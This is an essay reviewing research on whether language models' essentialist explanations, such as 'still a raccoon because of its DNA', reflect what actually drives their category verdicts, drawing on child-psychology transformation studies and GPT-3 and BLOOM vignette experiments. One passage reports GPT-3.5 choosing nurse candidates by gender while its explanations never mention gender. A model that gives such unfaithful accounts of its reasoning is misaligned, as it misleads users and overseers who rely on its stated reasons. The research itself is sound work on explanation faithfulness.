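# Do language models use the essences they cite when they explain category membership?

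## Essentialist explanations and what it means for one to be faithful

An essentialist explanation attributes what a thing is to something beneath its appearance, such as its DNA, its parentage or an inner nature. The standard example comes from developmental psychology. Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that had been surgically altered to look like a skunk, then asked them what the animal was. Researchers have since put similar stories to large language models. A model may well answer that the animal is still a raccoon, because surgery changed its looks but not its DNA.

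Most educated adults would accept that answer. It contains a verdict (the category the model assigns) and a reason, which names a factor (a property that could affect the verdict). The answer alone doesn't show whether the factor did affect the verdict. No published study seems to have collected reasons of this kind from a model and then tested whether the DNA or parentage they cite affected its verdicts. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments on people, studies of models' category judgments, and tests of the reasons models give on quite different tasks.

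### Candidates for an essence

Psychological essentialism is the tendency to believe that members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are and causes their visible traits. In *Childhood Essentialism*, Gelman calls it a cognitive bias that misleads people even about biological species. The members of a species do not all have an identical inner property, and what separates one species from another is found at the level of interbreeding populations. So a person or a model can give an essentialist reason that is good folk biology but only roughly right as science.

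For people who have studied biology at school, the obvious candidate for the hidden nature is DNA, or more loosely an animal's insides. Gelman's *Psychological essentialism in children* (2004) gives tiger DNA as an example of a causal essence because it causes the tiger's observable properties. Stripes, size and ferocity do not qualify, even if every tiger has them, because they do not cause those properties.

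Parentage is another candidate for the essence. On this view, the animal is a raccoon because its parents were raccoons, regardless of any later surgery. Psychologists elicit this belief with stories about infants switched at birth. In one, a newborn rabbit grows up among monkeys, and essentialist respondents say it will still want carrots. Because offspring get their DNA from their parents, a reason that cites one can often stand in for the other. But the beliefs are different, since someone who has never heard of genes can believe that animals inherit their kind from their parents.

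People often don't specify what the essence is. Gelman describes it as a placeholder, meaning that people believe something inside a dog makes it a dog without knowing what that something is. One child in this research said that every dog has "the same stuff" inside, but did not say what the stuff was. Different beliefs can fill the placeholder. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* gives the examples of what gold is made of and what a hammer is for.

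People may also treat purpose as part of an animal's essence. In *Explanation by essence*, Rose and Nichols defend teleological essentialism, the view that people treat what a thing is for, its telos, as at least part of its essence. Suppose scientists make a bee look like a spider. People still call it a bee if it still makes honey, but not if it now spins webs to catch insects. DNA produces visible traits, whereas a telos makes sense of them, as carrying food to the mouth makes sense of a fork's tines. Gelman therefore treats teleological essentialism as a related but different construct. Under that distinction, an essentialist justification is a stated reason that appeals to DNA, insides, origin or inner nature, and purpose is a rival factor that could change a verdict without appearing in the stated reason.

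In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues gave two language models transformation tasks, which are stories where a thing changes in some respects and the respondent decides what it now is. The stories set purpose against both appearance and material. A model could judge by purpose and still cite DNA when asked why.

Researchers disagree about whether people represent each category as having a single essence. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, a study of chemists and laypeople, notes that evidence for flexible concepts seems hard to reconcile with essentialism. If a person's idea of water shifts with the context, their judgments about what counts as water need not all depend on one hidden factor, and there is no reason to expect that a model's judgments do.

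### How a model writes a verdict and a reason

A language model computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Asked what the animal in the raccoon story is now, and why, the model might write "a raccoon" and then, with those words already in the text, "because its DNA has not changed". Nobody programs the strategy behind either part of the answer by hand. Anthropic explained in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its Claude models learn their strategies during training, and that these strategies are encoded in the billions of computations the models perform for every word they write.

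When the verdict comes first, nothing in this procedure ensures that the reason describes how the model reached it. The model only needs a continuation that fits "raccoon", and its training text has many sentences that tie animals to their DNA. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that the model's inner workings may differ between answering and explaining, so much that the two do not even share parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, go further, claiming that a model lacks access to the processes that generate its outputs. That is probably too strong as a claim about architecture. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, the computation for a later word can draw on internal states from earlier ones, so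 some trace of how the verdict came about remains available. But nothing guarantees that the model uses this trace when it writes the reason.

A user can also ask the model to give its reasoning before its answer. The mention of DNA then comes before the answer "raccoon" and may influence it, but the opening line of the story may already have made "raccoon" the likely answer.

### Two readings of "because"

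"It is a raccoon because of its DNA" can be a claim about what makes an animal a raccoon, which a biologist can assess without knowing who or what wrote it. It can also be a claim that the model classified the animal as a raccoon because of what the story said, or what the model inferred, about its DNA. Only facts about the model can make this second claim true.

A model's explanation can be reasonable biology but a false report of how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model answers "raccoon" and cites the animal's DNA, but it gave that answer because the story calls the animal a raccoon in its first sentence, or because the training data held many retellings of Keil's study with the adult answer attached. If the model would have answered "raccoon" even when the story gave the animal a skunk's DNA, its explanation is false because the DNA did not affect the answer.

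Conversely, Zhang and colleagues quote a kindergartner from Keil's work who called the altered raccoon a skunk "Because it looks like a skunk, it smells like a skunk". The remark reflects a poor theory of species, but it is an entirely believable account of why the child gave that answer.

An ordinary user who asks why the animal is still a raccoon probably wants to know about raccoons. A model that cites DNA has not necessarily misdescribed itself, because nobody asked it to describe itself. The second reading applies when someone does ask for a self-description, or when a reader takes the sentence as evidence of how the model sorts animals and expects it to use DNA in the next case.

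### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, did much to establish the terms "plausible" and "faithful" for this difference. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's output. A stated reason is therefore faithful if it names what influenced the verdict. They warn against letting people grade faithfulness, because someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and someone who does not understand it can only tell whether the explanation sounds right. Their worst case is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

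The DNA answer is highly plausible because it agrees with school biology and with the verdict most adults give. It would therefore sound right whatever process had produced it. Plausibility also depends on the audience. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that some medical explanations convince a layperson but not a doctor, and a taxonomist might similarly find the appeal to DNA glib.

A reason is unfaithful if it cites a factor that did not influence the verdict (false citation) or leaves out one that did (omission). Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of omission in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse: a man of 54 or a woman of 26, each with a couple of good qualities. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned traits or skills in 85% of cases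 and age in 62%, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

The swap reveals the omission, but it doesn't show how much the ages and skills cited in the explanations affected the choice. Testing that would require editing the ages and skills too. Matton and colleagues propose a standard that covers both problems, and they turn it into a numerical measure. By this standard, a faithful model's explanations often cite concepts that have large effects on its answers and seldom cite concepts that have negligible effects.

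An answer about the raccoon may have both faults. If the animal's unchanged habits determined the model's verdict but the model wrote about DNA, it cited a factor that had no effect and left out the one that did. The cited reason is then a post hoc justification, because the model reached its verdict on other grounds. A reason written after the verdict is not always post hoc in this sense, since it can still name the right factor.

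Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any reason short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found. They prefer to ask how faithful explanations are, for which models and on which inputs. Some evidence is favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from every model tested helped other models predict that model's behaviour, and that the best performers' explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful, because the reason it gives can correlate with the cause of a verdict without being that cause.

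### Three senses of "decision factor"

Whether DNA influenced a verdict is still ambiguous, because "DNA" could mean words in the prompt, something the model inferred, or a state inside the network.

Sometimes the factor is stated in the input. In one of Zhang and colleagues' stories, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. The result looks like a chicken, produces no eggs and helps to decompose organic matter. The text states both appearance and purpose, so an experimenter can test whether purpose matters with a counterfactual edit, changing the sentence about eggs and organic matter, keeping the rest fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes.

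A model can also infer a property that the prompt leaves out. If a story mentions surgery but not DNA, a model that has learned some biology can infer that the surgery did not change the DNA. Models do seem to make such unstated inferences. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, recounted in an online review of the paper, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for "Dallas" become active, then features for "Texas", which the question never mentions, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test a property that the model infers, an experimenter has to change the evidence behind the inference or add a sentence that overrides it.

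"Texas" in that example is also an internal representation, a pattern of activity in the network that carries a property. Altering this pattern while leaving the prompt unchanged tests whether the model's answer depends on it. The model's words are a poor guide to where such patterns are. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examined how six models represent numbers and found that all six marked the boundary where the digit count changes, but only two could identify the distinction when asked. A model may therefore have a representation that it cannot report. It may also have a representation of raccoon DNA that its verdict does not depend on.

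Parcalabescu and Frank object that edits to a prompt show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. The objection is sound against claims about internal representations, but an edit is the right way to test the more modest claim that a particular sentence in the prompt affected the verdict.

### Why essences are a hard case

Matton and colleagues could swap the nurses' genders because the prompt stated them. The raccoon story does not have to mention DNA, and if it doesn't, there is nothing to delete. Adding a sentence that says the DNA is intact and then deleting it does not help much, because the model can infer that fact from "raccoon" and "surgery". The verdict may therefore rest entirely on DNA even if it stays the same after the deletion.

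Herrewijnen and colleagues describe the general problem that a model may still assign a sentiment to a text after every word expressing one has been deleted, because it can fall back on stored knowledge. They therefore distrust deletion as a test of models' self-explanations. They grant that an unchanged answer can be evidence of unfaithfulness if the explanation credited the deleted words. Even that inference is uncertain when the explanation cites DNA, since it may refer to DNA the model inferred rather than to the deleted sentence about DNA.

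The candidates for an essence are also hard to change separately. Matton and colleagues assume that an experimenter can change one concept without affecting the rest, but a sensible reader who learns that the raccoon had skunks for parents will also revise their beliefs about its DNA, its insides and probably its habits. Parentage may then affect the model's verdict only through the DNA that the model infers from it, in which case DNA is a mediator. An explanation that cites only "inner nature" is even harder to test, because it names nothing specific that an experimenter could change. Gelman compares studying essences in people to detecting exoplanets, which astronomers infer from changes in the gravitational pull on nearby stars.

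An experimenter can state in the story that the surgeons replaced the animal's DNA with a skunk's. If the model's verdict changes, then DNA can affect the verdict when a story mentions it, but this doesn't show that DNA affected the verdict on the original story, which didn't mention it.

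## What people say about essences and what moves their judgments

Language models learn from human writing, and in much of it people explain what an animal is by citing its DNA, insides or parents. If the writers also classify animals by those factors, a model might learn both to cite them and to classify by them. Since the 1980s, psychologists have told people stories in which an animal changes and asked what it is now, and some have also asked people to explain their answers. People classify by essences less consistently than the raccoon study suggests.

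### Surgery, insides and upbringing

In Keil's 1989 raccoon study, children heard about a raccoon that ended up black with a white stripe and had implanted glands that made it smell like a skunk, according to JoVE's teaching video *categories and inductive inferences*. Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues report in *Teleological essentialism across development* that kindergartners (average age 5.8) thought it was now a skunk, while fourth graders (average age 9.9) thought it was still a raccoon. Keil told similar stories about artefacts, such as a tyre that became a shoe, and children of every age accepted those changes, so the older children were not simply rejecting every change of category.

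Keil concluded that children rely less on appearance and more on biology as they get older. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, repeated Keil's procedure with fifteen seven-year-olds, fifteen ten-year-olds and fifteen adults, and also classified the reasons they gave. For animals and other natural things, older participants gave more biological reasons and fewer reasons about appearance, and their judgments changed in the same way. Asplin also added unfamiliar creatures. In one story, surgeons made a hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings, look like a goose. Participants treated these cases like the familiar ones, so they seem to have been applying a general rule rather than recalling facts about particular animals.

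Some of Asplin's participants said that the animal had changed kind but that its babies would look like the original animal, which she had not expected. These people believed in inheritance but did not treat it as deciding the animal's kind. Someone like that could talk sincerely about heredity and still classify by appearance.

In *Insides and essences*, Gelman and Wellman (1991) studied children aged three to five, whom many psychologists then thought incapable of reasoning about what they could not see. In one study, three- and four-year-olds saw sets of three pictures, such as a pig, a piggy bank and a cow. They were asked which of the other two looked most like the pig (the piggy bank) and which had the same kinds of insides (the cow). Each child answered both questions for six sets, so guessing would give an average score of 6 out of 12. Three-year-olds averaged 7.0, only slightly better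 than chance, and four-year-olds averaged 8.8. The younger children's mistakes did not come from attending only to looks, since they said that things with the same insides looked alike about as often as they said that lookalikes had the same insides.

Children could know that pigs and cows have similar insides without classifying animals by their insides. A further experiment, described by Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007) in *Metamorphosis*, came closer to testing classification. Gelman and Wellman told children about an animal that had lost either its blood and bones or its fur and skin, and asked whether it was still the same kind of animal. The children's answers depended on the inner parts. In three other studies, Gelman and Wellman tested whether children believe in innate potential, an inborn nature that would show itself even in an animal growing up among another species. They concluded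 that by age four children firmly grasp the importance of both insides and essences.

Adults can also classify by genetic material rather than appearance when a story makes it explicit. Hampton and colleagues cite work by Barton and Komatsu (1989), whose participants no longer counted a horse as a horse once its chromosomes had changed, even though it still looked like one. They also counted any animal with horse chromosomes as a horse.

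### Three attempts at Rips's result

In another 1989 study, Lance Rips described changes that went deeper than surgery on an animal's coat. In one story, toxic waste turned a bird-like creature into one that looked and acted like an insect. The creature then mated with one of its original kind and had bird-like offspring. Rips asked people which kind the creature was more typical of and which kind it was more likely to be. Hampton and colleagues estimated the average ratings from his graphs, on a scale from 1 for the original kind to 10 for the new one, as about 7.1 for typicality and 4.5 for category membership. People seemed to think that the creature resembled an insect but was really a bird, and psychologists often cited the result as evidence that people classify by essence.

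But an average of 4.5, close to the middle of the scale, could have come from everyone being unsure or from opposite judgments cancelling out. To find out which, Hampton and colleagues wrote 16 new stories in which an animal that "looked and acted just like" one species came to look and act just like another. Toxic contamination caused the change in half of the stories, and natural development in the rest. Every story ended by saying that the offspring resembled the original animal.

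In Experiment 1, 32 Princeton undergraduates rated both typicality and membership and wrote down their reasons. After the toxic change, typicality averaged 8.5 and membership 4.8, so Rips's split between the two ratings reappeared. But the membership average combined opposing judgments, with twelve students consistently saying that the animal had changed kind and twenty saying that it had not.

Rating the same animal on two scales may have led the students to look for a difference between the scales. In Experiment 2, each of 48 new students therefore rated only typicality, only membership, or only a softer version of membership that asked whether the animal was "more of" one kind or the other. This time, membership ratings closely followed typicality ratings, and only 8 of the 32 students who judged membership showed an essentialist pattern.

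Hampton and colleagues expected essentialist answers to become more common again in Experiment 3, which made the change of category obvious. Undergraduates at the University of Georgia classified each animal before and after its change, choosing between the two kinds. For 47 of the 93 students, the researchers left out the final sentence about offspring. Essentialist answers were even rarer than before.

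| Experiment | Judged by appearance and behaviour | Said a toxic change left the kind the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1: typicality and membership together | 12 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| 2: membership only | 19 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| 3: before and after, offspring described | 37 of 46 | 6 of 46 |
| 3: before and after, offspring omitted | 46 of 47 | 1 of 47 |

The remaining students fitted no consistent pattern. Across the three experiments, excluding the group that did not read about offspring, only 7 of 110 people gave all the answers that Rips had taken as typical. Hampton and colleagues concluded that strict essentialist classification is relatively rare and depends heavily on the task. They could not explain why it was so much rarer in Experiment 3, which used different questions, a different student population, and computers instead of paper booklets.

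These results are compatible with Keil's. His surgeons altered the surface, whereas the toxic waste altered nearly everything the animal did, so a person might reasonably infer that its inner workings had changed too. Hampton and colleagues prefer this explanation. They propose that people think of a species as a system of deeper causes that maintains an animal's looks and behaviour, and accept that this system can change. The students' reasons only partly support this. In Experiment 1, ten of the twelve who judged by appearance mentioned something deeper at least once. In Experiment 2, about half of the students who judged by appearance never did, and they may have been choosing the most useful name for something that looks and acts like a bee.

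### Did the students' reasons match their verdicts?

Students' reasons in Experiment 1 closely matched their judgments. Those who said the animal had changed kind almost always cited its looks and behaviour. Those who always kept it in its original category often cited its offspring. One wrote that because the offspring were still walruses, "genetics say it's a walrus". The stories never mentioned genetics; the student inferred it from a sentence about the offspring's appearance.

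But a reason made up after a verdict would also fit it. Experiment 3 provided a better test by leaving out the sentence about offspring, a counterfactual edit of a factor that essentialists had cited. The proportion of essentialists fell from 13% to 2%, which suggests that the offspring influenced at least some of them. The evidence is thin because the difference is between six people and one, and the researchers tested one group before the other instead of assigning students at random.

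Offspring may also have influenced people without changing their verdicts. A student in Experiment 1 called an animal an octopus but wrote that its jellyfish-like offspring "lessen our confidence". In Experiment 3, confidence after the change averaged 4.0 out of 5 among people who had read about the offspring and 4.4 among those who had not. The student's remark may therefore have been accurate, even though the offspring did not decide the verdict. A test that counts only reversed verdicts would miss this influence.

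### Two criteria for the same kind

People can also judge that something is a member of a kind in one sense but not in another. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, a liquid looks, tastes and quenches thirst like water but has a different chemical makeup. The standard philosophical answer is that the liquid is not water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, gave online participants this story and similar ones about gold and tigers. Participants could say that the thing was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that there was a sense in which it was but ultimately also a sense in which it was not. The two-sense answer was the most popular for all three, chosen by 68% for gold, 54% for water and 42% for tigers. When the thing also looked different from the familiar kind, most people simply said that it was not a member.

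Tobia and colleagues argue that people have two separate criteria for natural kinds, one based on superficial features and the other on deeper causal properties. On this view, the liquid fully meets one criterion and fails the other, rather than being a borderline case. The stories may have encouraged the split, though, because accepting them already meant partly accepting that the category term has two senses. In the stories, scientists put the thing in a different category, but this was "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification".

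The setting also affected which criterion people used. Tobia and colleagues described a salmon with genes modified for faster growth and asked whether it was a salmon. People agreed more readily when the fish was on sale at a farmers' market than when it was meant for testing in a laboratory. Graduate students at elite American universities showed the same effect as people recruited online, so poor education or careless reading is an unlikely explanation.

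A stated reason can accurately describe one judgment without describing a rule that the person uses everywhere. Someone in the laboratory version could honestly say that the fish is not a salmon because its genes differ, and that might correctly describe how they made the judgment. The reason would still mislead anyone who used it to predict what the same person would say at the market.

### Believing that an essence exists

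Psychologists can also ask people directly whether a category has an essence. In *Causal essentialism in kinds*, Ahn, Taylor and colleagues invented categories such as the "egoogle", an animal with three listed features. Some participants read that egoogles were a kind of animal, while others read that a high school student had given the name to animals on the even-numbered pages of a Google search. The researchers then asked whether all and only egoogles shared something that also caused their other features, "whether or not we know what that thing is". The phrase "all and only" makes the essence necessary and sufficient for membership.

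Thirty-one Yale undergraduates rated from 1 to 8 how strongly they agreed that categories had essences. The average was 5.8 for categories described as real kinds and 3.7 for arbitrary ones, even though the listed features were identical. Agreement was above the midpoint for artefacts and disorders as well as for living things. So people will endorse an essence for a category they have just heard of merely because someone calls it a real kind. In a later experiment with invented mental disorders, agreement for real kinds averaged only 5.0 on a nine-point scale, which was higher than for arbitrary groups but hardly shows firm belief.

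Ahn and colleagues treat their result as evidence against the view that Hampton and colleagues defend. Both findings can be right, because Ahn's participants said whether an essence exists and Hampton's said what a particular animal was. People may believe in essences in general but set that belief aside when they classify, though neither team put both questions to the same people. Ahn and colleagues point to a similar mismatch between what people say about a category and how its members are actually grouped. In work by Brooks, Squire-Graydon and Wood (2007), participants endorsed defining features for categories that clearly had none.

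### Purpose as an essence or as a cue to one

Rose and Nichols based their case for purpose as an essence on adults' judgments about altered animals, such as the bee made to look like a spider. Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues tested the idea on children aged four to twelve at a museum in Phoenix. They planned to test 60 children but tested only 40 because the pandemic ended the study early. In their stories, doctors changed an animal's appearance, its purpose, both or neither. Changing the purpose cut the odds that a child would call it the same animal by a factor of about 4.5, and changing the appearance cut them by a factor of about 6.7. The difference between the two effects was not statistically reliable.

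In *Teleology and generics*, Rose, Zhang and colleagues compared how purpose and other properties affect category judgments. They invented creatures with one behavioural, one biological, one social and one purposive property each, then wrote stories in which toxic waste replaced one property with its counterpart from another creature. Replacing the purpose changed category ratings the most. On a seven-point scale, it changed them by 0.4 points more than replacing the biological property did when the story described the species in general, and by 0.6 points more when the story described an individual.

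This is weaker support for purpose as an essence than it may seem, because the study's biological properties were warm blood, hair, long legs and pointy ears, none of which is a likely candidate for an essence. No participant weighed making honey against having bee DNA. The label "purpose" was also uncertain, since only 54% of participants in an earlier sorting task classified making honey as a purpose.

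Neufeld (2021) and Joo and Yousif (2022) criticised the theory on the grounds that purpose may be only a cue to an animal's insides. A bee that starts spinning webs would need organs and instincts that bees lack, so anyone who hears about the webs can infer that something inside the bee has changed, and might classify it on that basis. To separate the two accounts, a story would have to change the purpose while convincing readers that nothing inside had changed. The children's stories did not do this. They mentioned only visible parts, such as a bee's wings, antennae and legs.

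Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues respond that transformation tasks have been a main source of evidence for essentialism in general, so rejecting them would also weaken the case for DNA and insides. This is a fair warning to anyone who distrusts the tasks only when the results support purpose. But it doesn't answer the objection about cues, because people who raise that objection agree that purpose changes verdicts and dispute how it does so.

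This dispute affects whether a stated reason counts as faithful. Suppose a person reads about the web-spinning bee, calls it a spider and explains that its insides must have changed. If people use purpose only as a cue to an animal's insides, the explanation is faithful but incomplete, because it gives the inference behind the judgment and omits the cue. If people classify by purpose directly, the explanation cites a reason the person didn't use. The person would give the same verdict and explanation in either case, and asking for more detail may not help.

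### How well people know their own reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in their review *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their demonstrations, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and they strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited the stockings' quality, and when asked about position, they denied that it had mattered.

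Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain such choices with shared theories about what usually leads to them. Quality is a sensible reason to prefer a pair of stockings, so people cite it. On this view, an explanation is accurate when the shared theory is right about the case, and observers who didn't make the choice can often guess the same explanation. "Because of its DNA" may well be this sort of explanation. Everyone with some schooling knows the theory and can apply it to a raccoon without noticing what prompted their own answer.

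The parallel is limited because shoppers do not regard a stocking's position as a reason to buy it, whereas participants in Hampton's experiments read about offspring and regarded them as relevant. People may report factors they consider relevant more accurately. Essentialist answers became less common when the offspring sentence was removed, which fits this possibility, but that result compares groups. To test whether individuals know their own reasons, researchers would have to edit the factors each person cites and see whether that person's verdict changes.

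### What this predicts for a model trained on text

This suggests the hypothesis that a language model could learn to write essentialist explanations without learning to classify by the factors it cites. People already connect such explanations only loosely to their classifications, as shown by the students who inferred an essence for "egoogles" and the participants who judged that an animal had changed kind but its offspring had not. A model that learned from people's writing would have examples of both the explanations and the looser classifications.

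Ordinary text gives another reason to expect a gap between the essences models cite and the features they use. Raccoon DNA, parentage, looks and habits almost always occur together, so a model could predict the word "raccoon" from looks and habits alone and seldom be wrong. It could learn separately that sentences about what an animal really is tend to mention DNA. Ignoring DNA when classifying an animal would hurt its predictions only on unusual texts, such as biology lessons on lookalike species or retellings of Keil's study. People may also write explanations that cite DNA mostly in scientific settings, where Tobia and colleagues found that deeper properties count for more. If so, those explanations would overstate how often people use DNA in other settings.

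The hypothesis could easily be false. Text about genetics is plentiful, and predicting it well may require a model to work out what follows when DNA and appearance indicate different categories. A model could then learn the rule along with the wording, as Asplin's older participants evidently had when they applied it to the hoatzin. We can't tell from human data which possibility is right, though researchers have since given some of the same vignettes to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. A model that has learned only the wording should still cite DNA in stories where changing the DNA would not change its verdict.

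## Vignette experiments on what moves a model's verdict

In 2023 Zhang and colleagues gave the psychologists' stories to two language models, GPT-3 and the open multilingual model BLOOM, to study where people's essentialist beliefs come from. If a system trained on text sorts altered animals the way people do, language alone may be enough to pass those beliefs on. The experiments also measure how much particular facts in a story change a model's verdict, which we need to know to judge the model's explanations. Both models are long out of date, and later ones may behave differently.

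### The old stories, put to GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues began by repeating studies from seven papers, including Keil's and Hampton's. Some used transformation tasks. Others, such as work by Waxman, Medin and Ross (2007), used upbringing tasks, in which an animal grows up among another species and the respondent says what it is. The researchers put each of 129 conditions to each model 50 times, using a version of GPT-3 called text-curie-001. The models replied in free text, so they had GPT-3 pick out the word that gave the verdict. Two of the researchers checked a random half of these extractions and found 99% were right.

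An answer counted as correct if it matched the choice that most people had made in the original study.

| Original study | Task | GPT-3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Nichols (2019) | Transformation | 75% | 48% |
| Rose and Nichols (2019) | Upbringing | 69% | 48% |
| Rose and Nichols (2020) | Transformation | 63% | 59% |
| Rose and Nichols (2020) | Upbringing | 70% | 65% |
| Gelman and Wellman (1991) | Transformation | 37% | 75% |
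| Gelman and Wellman (1991) | Upbringing | 19% | 40% |
| Keil | Transformation | 49% | 42% |
| Waxman and colleagues (2007) | Upbringing | 7% | 27% |
| Hampton and colleagues (2007) | Transformation | 91% | 68% |
| Barton and Komatsu (1989) | Transformation | 72% | 2% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that GPT-3 did well where the stories said what a thing was for or what it was made of. They treat the 91% on Hampton's stories as a control, since those animals came to look and act entirely like another species. Their explanation doesn't fit the result for Gelman and Wellman, who asked about animals that had lost either their insides or their outsides. That is surely information about what an animal is made of, yet GPT-3 agreed with people only 37% of the time.

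The upbringing scores matter more for essentialist explanations, because parentage is one of the reasons a model is likely to cite. GPT-3 scored 19% on Gelman and Wellman's stories and 7% on Waxman's. Guessing between two species would give about 50%. The published percentages don't show whether GPT-3 usually assigned the animal to the species that raised it or often gave no clear answer, which the researchers coded as "unsure". Either way, it usually didn't classify the animal by its birth parents, whereas most people did.

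Agreement with the majority is a crude measure of how closely a model's judgments match people's. Suppose 70% of people call an altered animal a raccoon. A model that always says "raccoon" scores 100%, while one that reproduces the human split scores only 70%. The kindergartners in Keil's study also disagreed with the fourth graders about the raccoon, so no single majority represents his result.

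One of the old studies, by Barton and Komatsu, included a story about a horse whose chromosomes changed. GPT-3 agreed with people on 72% of its answers to that study, but that figure also covers stories about purpose, so we can't tell from it how GPT-3 responded to the change in chromosomes.

### Changing purpose, material and appearance

For their new experiments, Zhang and colleagues switched to text-davinci-002, another version of GPT-3, and wrote stories about twelve things. Four were animals (chicken, cow, worm, bat), four were non-living natural kinds (lightning, cloud, sun, soil) and four were artefacts (bed, microwave, lotion, keychain). In each story, scientists perform a procedure to turn one thing into another from the same group. Each group has 12 such pairs, and they collected five answers for each pair in each condition.

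The purposes came from GPT-3 itself. The researchers asked it ten times what the purpose of a chicken was and wrote the most frequent answer into the stories. That answer was to produce eggs, although roosters are chickens too and don't lay them. This method ensured that the stories changed a purpose GPT-3 itself gives for chickens. It also means that the experiment may partly measure how strongly GPT-3 associates eggs with chickens, whether the question goes from chickens to eggs or from eggs to chickens.

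Experiment 1 varied appearance and purpose separately. After the procedure, the animal might look like a worm but still produce eggs, or look like a chicken but only help to decompose organic matter. GPT-3 then chose between "chicken" and "worm". The effect of a factor is the probability that the model chooses the new category when that factor has changed, minus the probability when it has not. The effect was .80 for purpose and .11 for appearance.

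Experiment 2 replaced purpose with what the thing was made of, again according to GPT-3. Changing the material had an effect of .46, and changing the appearance .26. Experiment 3 varied all three factors at once. The table gives the results by group. The approximate figures in the first two rows are calculated from the overall effects and differences that Zhang and colleagues report.

| GPT-3 | Artefacts | Animals | Non-living natural kinds |
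|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of purpose (Experiment 1) | about .97 | about .78 | about .66 |
| Effect of material (Experiment 2) | about .50 | about .33 | about .56 |
| Purpose minus material (Experiment 3) | .74 | .59 | .07 |
| Material minus appearance (Experiment 3) | .14 | .14 | .43 |

An effect of .78 for animals is possible only if GPT-3 named the new animal at least 78% of the time when the purpose had changed. All of those animals had started out as something else, presumably with parents of that kind, and GPT-3 renamed them despite their origin. The stories do not specify whether the animals' genes changed, so someone who classifies by DNA might give the same answers by assuming that a procedure able to turn a chicken into a worm must have rewritten its genes.

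In Experiment 2, what a thing is made of affected GPT-3's verdicts least for animals and more for artefacts. On the traditional view of essentialism, material should matter for natural kinds, such as animals, and not for artefacts.

BLOOM's verdicts changed much less. Purpose had an effect of .15 in Experiment 1 and material .08 in Experiment 2, and appearance had no reliable effect in either. In Experiment 3, purpose reliably outweighed material only for artefacts, by .12. Material outweighed appearance by .17 for artefacts and .13 for animals, with no reliable difference for non-living kinds. (The written summary of these results lists non-living kinds instead of animals, but the reported intervals don't support that.) Zhang and colleagues advise caution about the BLOOM results because they had to limit its answers to five tokens (words or word fragments) to prevent rambling, and most of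 the answers then came out as "unsure". BLOOM was also tested on purposes and materials that GPT-3 had supplied, which may have suited it less well.

### Essence or telltale feature

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 categorises by essence. They consider whether it relies instead on diagnostic features, which indicate what a thing is, but reject this because transformation tasks are the classic test of essentialism. They reason that if a respondent still gives a thing the same name after radical change, as long as one property survives, then the respondent treats that property as essential.

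That reasoning doesn't rule out a system that merely weighs clues. Such a system would choose "worm" over "chicken" if told that a thing only helps to decompose organic matter. Keil's older children passed a harder test by saying that an altered animal was still a raccoon, even though every feature they were told it now had suggested a skunk. GPT-3 could count as an essentialist without going against the stated features in this way, because the supposed essence was always in the story.

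The choice of items also supports the clue explanation. The researchers picked things they expected to have mutually exclusive purposes, but they report no such selection for materials. Chickens and worms have very different purposes but are made of much the same material, whereas lightning and soil have little material in common. If GPT-3 went by whichever fact best separated the two options, material should have counted for less among animals than among non-living things. It did, at about .33 for animals and .56 for non-living things. In Experiment 3, where both facts were available, purpose led material by only .07 for non-living things. The explanation fits artefacts less well, because purpose led by .74 even though lotion and a keychain are made of quite different materials.

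Some of the gap between the effects of purpose and appearance may come from the wording. In the stories, tests had found that the thing no longer served its old purpose and "only" served the new one. Only one clause described its appearance, and it used the phrase "looked like" a chicken, which in English often implies that the thing isn't one. Zhang and colleagues instead think that using the category's name should have made appearance especially influential, so they find its small effect more telling.

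Rose, Zhang and Gerstenberg's study of people, *Teleological properties matter more for categorization*, included a check for diagnostic features that the GPT-3 study lacked. The researchers worried that "makes honey" might change people's verdicts about invented creatures only because it brings bees to mind. They gave three older language models prompts such as "An animal that makes honey is a ..." and recorded the five most likely completions. They then calculated the entropy of the completions' probabilities *p*, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is low when a property suggests one animal and high when it suggests many. In a statistical model of people's ratings that included both entropy and whether the property was a purpose, purpose still raised the ratings by 0.69 points on the seven-point scale, while entropy no longer reliably predicted them.

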